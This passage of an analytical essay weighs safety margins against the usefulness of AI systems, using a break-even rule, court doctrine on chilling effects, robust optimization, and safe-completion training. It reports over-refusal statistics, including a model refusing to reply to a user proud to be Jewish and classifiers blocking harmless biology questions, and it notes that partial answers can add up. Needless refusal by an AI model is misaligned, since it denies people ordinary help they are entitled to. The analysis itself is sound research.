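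Some people see the veto as an advantage when the stakes are high enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that would make AI chips obey rules set by several parties. It suggests that giving each party a veto could be desirable, since AI development might threaten everyone's survival and should perhaps have the consent of all major stakeholders. If the parties couldn't agree on new rules, the chips would return to a stricter basic set. It also says major states would probably refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

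*The Axiom of Consent* accepts that unanimity may be impossible, but insists that any lower threshold binds some people without their authorization and that the result shouldn't be called consent. This is fair, but a veto also binds people without their authorization, since those who want the robots but have to live with the vans haven't authorized the vans. A city that takes unanimity seriously should apply the same test to its existing traffic, and if neither vans nor robots pass, it needs another way to choose between them.

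A city could also ask people to support their vetoes with evidence. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) simulated parties voting on changes to a decision rule they shared. When two of three votes were enough, two parties passed a change that harmed the third. When the vote had to be unanimous, a party that was wrong could block a correct change. These conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent tester measured the disputed cases again, but the simulated tester always knew the truth. A real tester could settle disputes about facts, but not about what counts as safe.

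## How much usefulness is lost and how some can be regained

Vetoes, margins and strict sharpenings all make a system refuse some acts that would have been fine. To find out whether the protection is worth it, an author has to quantify those refusals and compare them with the harm that the protection prevents.

### Measuring the cost

One measure of the cost is

value of the acceptable acts refused / value of all acceptable acts.

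Suppose customers request 100 robot deliveries in a week. Eighty involve only clearly safe passes, 15 involve a borderline pass, and 5 involve a clearly unsafe one. A conservative robot makes only the first 80. On the most lenient sharpening, 95 deliveries are acceptable, and the robot refuses 15 of them, or 16%. If one of those 15 is urgent medicine worth $50 and each of the others is worth $2, as are the 80 it makes, the robot refuses $78 of the $238 in acceptable deliveries, or 33%. Coverage, the figure researchers report for learners that answer only when all their hypotheses agree, would not reflect this difference because it weights every case equally.

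On the strictest sharpening, only the 80 deliveries were acceptable, so refusing the 15 borderline ones lost no usefulness. It also prevented 15 unsafe deliveries on that sharpening, but none on the most lenient. The people who think caution prevented nothing therefore also think it lost the most usefulness, and more careful counting will not make the two sides agree on how much was lost.

### The break-even rule

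For a single borderline act, let p be the probability that it is acceptable, B its benefit if it is, and H its harm if it isn't. Allowing the act gains p·B − (1 − p)·H on average, and refusing it gains nothing. So the act is worth allowing only if

p·B > (1 − p)·H,

which is the same as p > H/(B + H).

If an ordinary parcel is worth $2 and an unsafe pass does $198 of harm on average, the robot should make a borderline pass only if p is above 99%. For the $50 medicine, the threshold is 80%. For a joke that would please one reader about as much as it might offend another, it is 50%. If refusing itself does harm R, as when a waiting robot blocks someone's way, the threshold falls to (H − R)/(B + H).

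A conservative specification rules out every borderline act, whatever these numbers are. For the ordinary parcel, it will usually agree with the break-even rule. It departs furthest from the rule where an act is probably fine and a mistake would do little harm. For example, if 1,000 borderline jokes each have a 90% chance of being acceptable, and B and H are both 1, telling them all would gain about 900 and lose about 100, while refusing them all would gain nothing.

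Defenders of the strict rule can reply that some harm is irreversible. If each act has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that ends the whole service, the service has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 acts, and if it ends, every later benefit is lost. A refused act, by contrast, can still be allowed later, when people know more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this kind of reason for launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected to frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Someone who favours the break-even rule can still include the lost future benefits in H, which makes H large but not infinite.

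A better reply is that the probabilities are unreliable. If B is $1 and H is $1 million, p must exceed 0.999999. Nobody who has seen a type of request only a few hundred times can distinguish that from 0.9999, yet at 0.9999 each permitted act loses about $99 on average. It is also unclear what p measures if "safe" has no hidden boundary. These objections matter much less for the jokes, where p could be wrong by 20 percentage points without changing the decision. A strict rule is therefore easiest to defend where one mistake would do more harm than thousands of refusals.

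### How often language models refuse harmless requests

Two early benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that look dangerous on the surface. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both in an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

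| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so its refusals gave little protection. Llama did worse than Qwen on both measures.

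Falcon refused about 8.7 more harmless requests per hundred than Qwen, but gave 0.16 fewer unsafe answers per hundred harmful requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, that is about 5,400 extra needless refusals for each unsafe answer avoided. Those refusals would be justified if the unsafe answers were usable instructions for a weapon, but clearly not if they were insults.

Some groups also lose more usefulness than others, and a rule meant to protect a group can lead a model to refuse its members' ordinary messages. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to reply to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

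These are mostly small, older models, and the lack of correlation between them doesn't mean that a model can be made more cautious without becoming less useful. When developers train a model to refuse more harmful requests, it often refuses more harmless ones as well. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares training methods on several base models and finds that one method, R2D, blocks many harmful requests but often causes many more needless refusals. Anthropic reports that, on tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

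For the most capable models, much of the caution now comes from separate classifiers that screen requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that they triggered on roughly 8% of tasks in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures overstate the lost usefulness because they include justified refusals, but the safeguards affect biologists far more than the 5% average suggests.

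Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The cybersecurity classifiers for the public version, Fable 5.1, kept a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, so they still blocked some harmless uses.

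### Why courts count caution as a harm

American courts treat excessive caution about speech as an injury. In the 1950s, California gave veterans a tax exemption only if they swore that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government by force. If an official doubted a claim, the veteran had to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this procedure in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), because someone who has to prove that their speech is lawful must "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and will avoid saying things the law allows.

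The Court later applied the phrase to vague laws. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), it struck down an oath that required teachers in Washington State to promote respect for the flag and for American institutions. A teacher who took the oath could hardly tell whether a lesson on the government's mistakes would break it, so the safest course was not to give the lesson, a result lawyers call the chilling effect.

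A conservative specification deliberately excludes some lawful behavior to keep a system well clear of unlawful behavior. This isn't a concern when a robot slows down beside a walking frame, since the robot has no right to move fast. But an assistant that avoids every borderline political question deprives its users of lawful information, and they may not notice what is missing.

In *Speiser*, the Court also reasoned that when one side has something of exceptional value at stake, such as a criminal defendant's liberty, the other side should bear the risk of error by having to prove its case. The break-even rule expresses the same principle in numbers. Default-deny requires proof that an act is permissible, which makes sense if wrongly permitting it is much worse than wrongly refusing it, but the Court thought the opposite was true of most speech.

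### Refusing fewer clear cases

An author can regain some usefulness without giving up any protection, because real systems also refuse many acts that are clearly fine. Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, described the harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Most of the newly allowed requests were everyday ones, such as explaining a lab result. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same request could serve research or a weapon. It also still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

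Replacing the classifier keeps the whole guarantee in principle, since the specification still accepts only clear cases. But a new classifier can make new mistakes, so its developers have to check that it still catches the old attacks. Borderline requests stay blocked, and the specification's author has to give something up to recover any of them.

### Limiting how many terms take their worst value

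A worst-case rule can be needlessly strict when it adds up many uncertain quantities, because they are unlikely all to be at their worst together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose a planner chooses amounts xⱼ to maximize their total value, subject to a limit b. Each unit of item j uses up aⱼ of the limit, or up to aⱼ + âⱼ at worst. The planner picks a number Γ and requires

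Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the largest sum of âⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ items) ≤ b.

The plan is certain to stay within the limit as long as no more than Γ items exceed their estimates. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to the number of items allows for the full worst case.

Bertsimas and Sim tested this on the problem of choosing which of 200 items to pack under a weight limit, when each weight could be wrong by up to 10%. Protecting against errors in all the weights lowered the value of the load by 5.5%. Protecting against errors in about 37 of them lowered it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%, provided the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low.

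Vagueness rarely works like this. Suppose a city forbids robots to "disturb a street too much" at night, and the operator turns this into a limit of 100 points. A delivery counts for 4 points, or 5 if the robot's reversing beep is a disturbance. Ignoring the beep allows 25 deliveries, and always counting it allows 20. With Γ = 4, which assumes that the beep counts for at most four deliveries, the operator could make 24, since 24 × 4 + 4 = 100. But the beep is the same every time, so on any reasonable reading it counts for all 24 deliveries or for none. If it counts, the total is 120, which is over the limit. Γ = 4 therefore protects only against unreasonable readings that count up to four of the beeps and ignore the rest.

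The method suits a norm better when the doubts concern different things, such as the beep, the headlights and the hour, and few people are strict about all of them. The operator then gives up protection against any reading that is strict about more than Γ of these things. If no reasonable person holds such a reading, the operator loses nothing, but could have left it out of the set of sharpenings from the start.

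### Settling borderline cases one at a time

An authority can also rule on particular cases and let the rulings accumulate. Suppose the city rules that passing at 0.8 m/s is safe at a clearance of half a metre. Slowing down or leaving more room never makes a safe pass unsafe, so the ruling also covers every speed up to 0.8 m/s at half a metre or more. Travelling ten metres at that clearance now takes 12.5 seconds instead of 20. At a clearance of 0.3 metres the old limit still applies, because the city hasn't ruled on passes that close.

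Courts work much this way. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court said the words "tends to disturb" might have troubled it on their own. But Illinois courts had already read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence. The Supreme Court therefore expected them to limit Rockford's ban to actual or imminent disruption, and held that the ordinance was not too vague. The Chicago rulings thus gave some certainty to people who wanted to protest quietly near a school in Rockford.

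After a ruling, the robot's acts are no longer guaranteed to be permitted under every original sharpening. The robot now passes people at 0.8 m/s at a distance of half a metre, even if they still think that is unsafe. If the ruling comes from a city with the authority to settle the norm, the robot still satisfies every sharpening that remains admissible. But an operator that issues its own rulings has only overridden the people who disagree.

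Rulings can also drift. If the city approves 0.85 m/s because it is hardly faster than 0.8, and continues in steps of 0.05, the fifteenth step reaches 1.55 m/s, which every original sharpening forbids at half a metre. The city should therefore compare each new case with the original clear cases as well as the latest ruling. Settling cases one at a time is also slow. In *Baggett*, the Court declined to wait for state courts to clarify the oath, because piecemeal rulings would cause long delays and people would be afraid to speak in the meantime. An operator can reduce the delay by first submitting the cases that come up most often and have the most at stake.

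### Partial answers

A model often has options besides refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training on this point for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to judge whether a request was malicious, then comply or refuse. It gave full electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when a user asked neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

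The new training judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to answer fully, to give only general guidance, or to decline with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and had people compare the models' answers to requests about illicit behaviour. The raters judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a separate test on biological risks, automated graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so only the matched pair isolates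 the effect of the training.

OpenAI gave up the guarantee by using a reward formula that gives borderline violations an intermediate safety score. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 earns 0.72, while a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.6 earns only 0.6, so training favours the borderline one. A conservative version would reward only answers with s = 1. This would preserve the guarantee, at least as a training target, and the model could still offer general guidance when that guidance was clearly acceptable. Yuan and colleagues instead accept some borderline content, and their evidence suggests that the remaining failures do less harm.

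*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the same boundary between refusing and answering, but aims for refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives. This loses no protection as long as the alternatives are clearly acceptable, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for. Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to a less capable model, which may answer it. This lowers H in the break-even rule because a weaker model can give less dangerous help, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is acceptable under every sharpening. Anthropic also gives verified life scientists access with looser safeguards, which raises p. The protection then depends on the identity checks and on what those scientists do with the answers.

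Partial answers can add up, just as an agent's permitted steps can. Ten general answers about a dangerous process may together contain the detail that a model would have withheld from any one of them.
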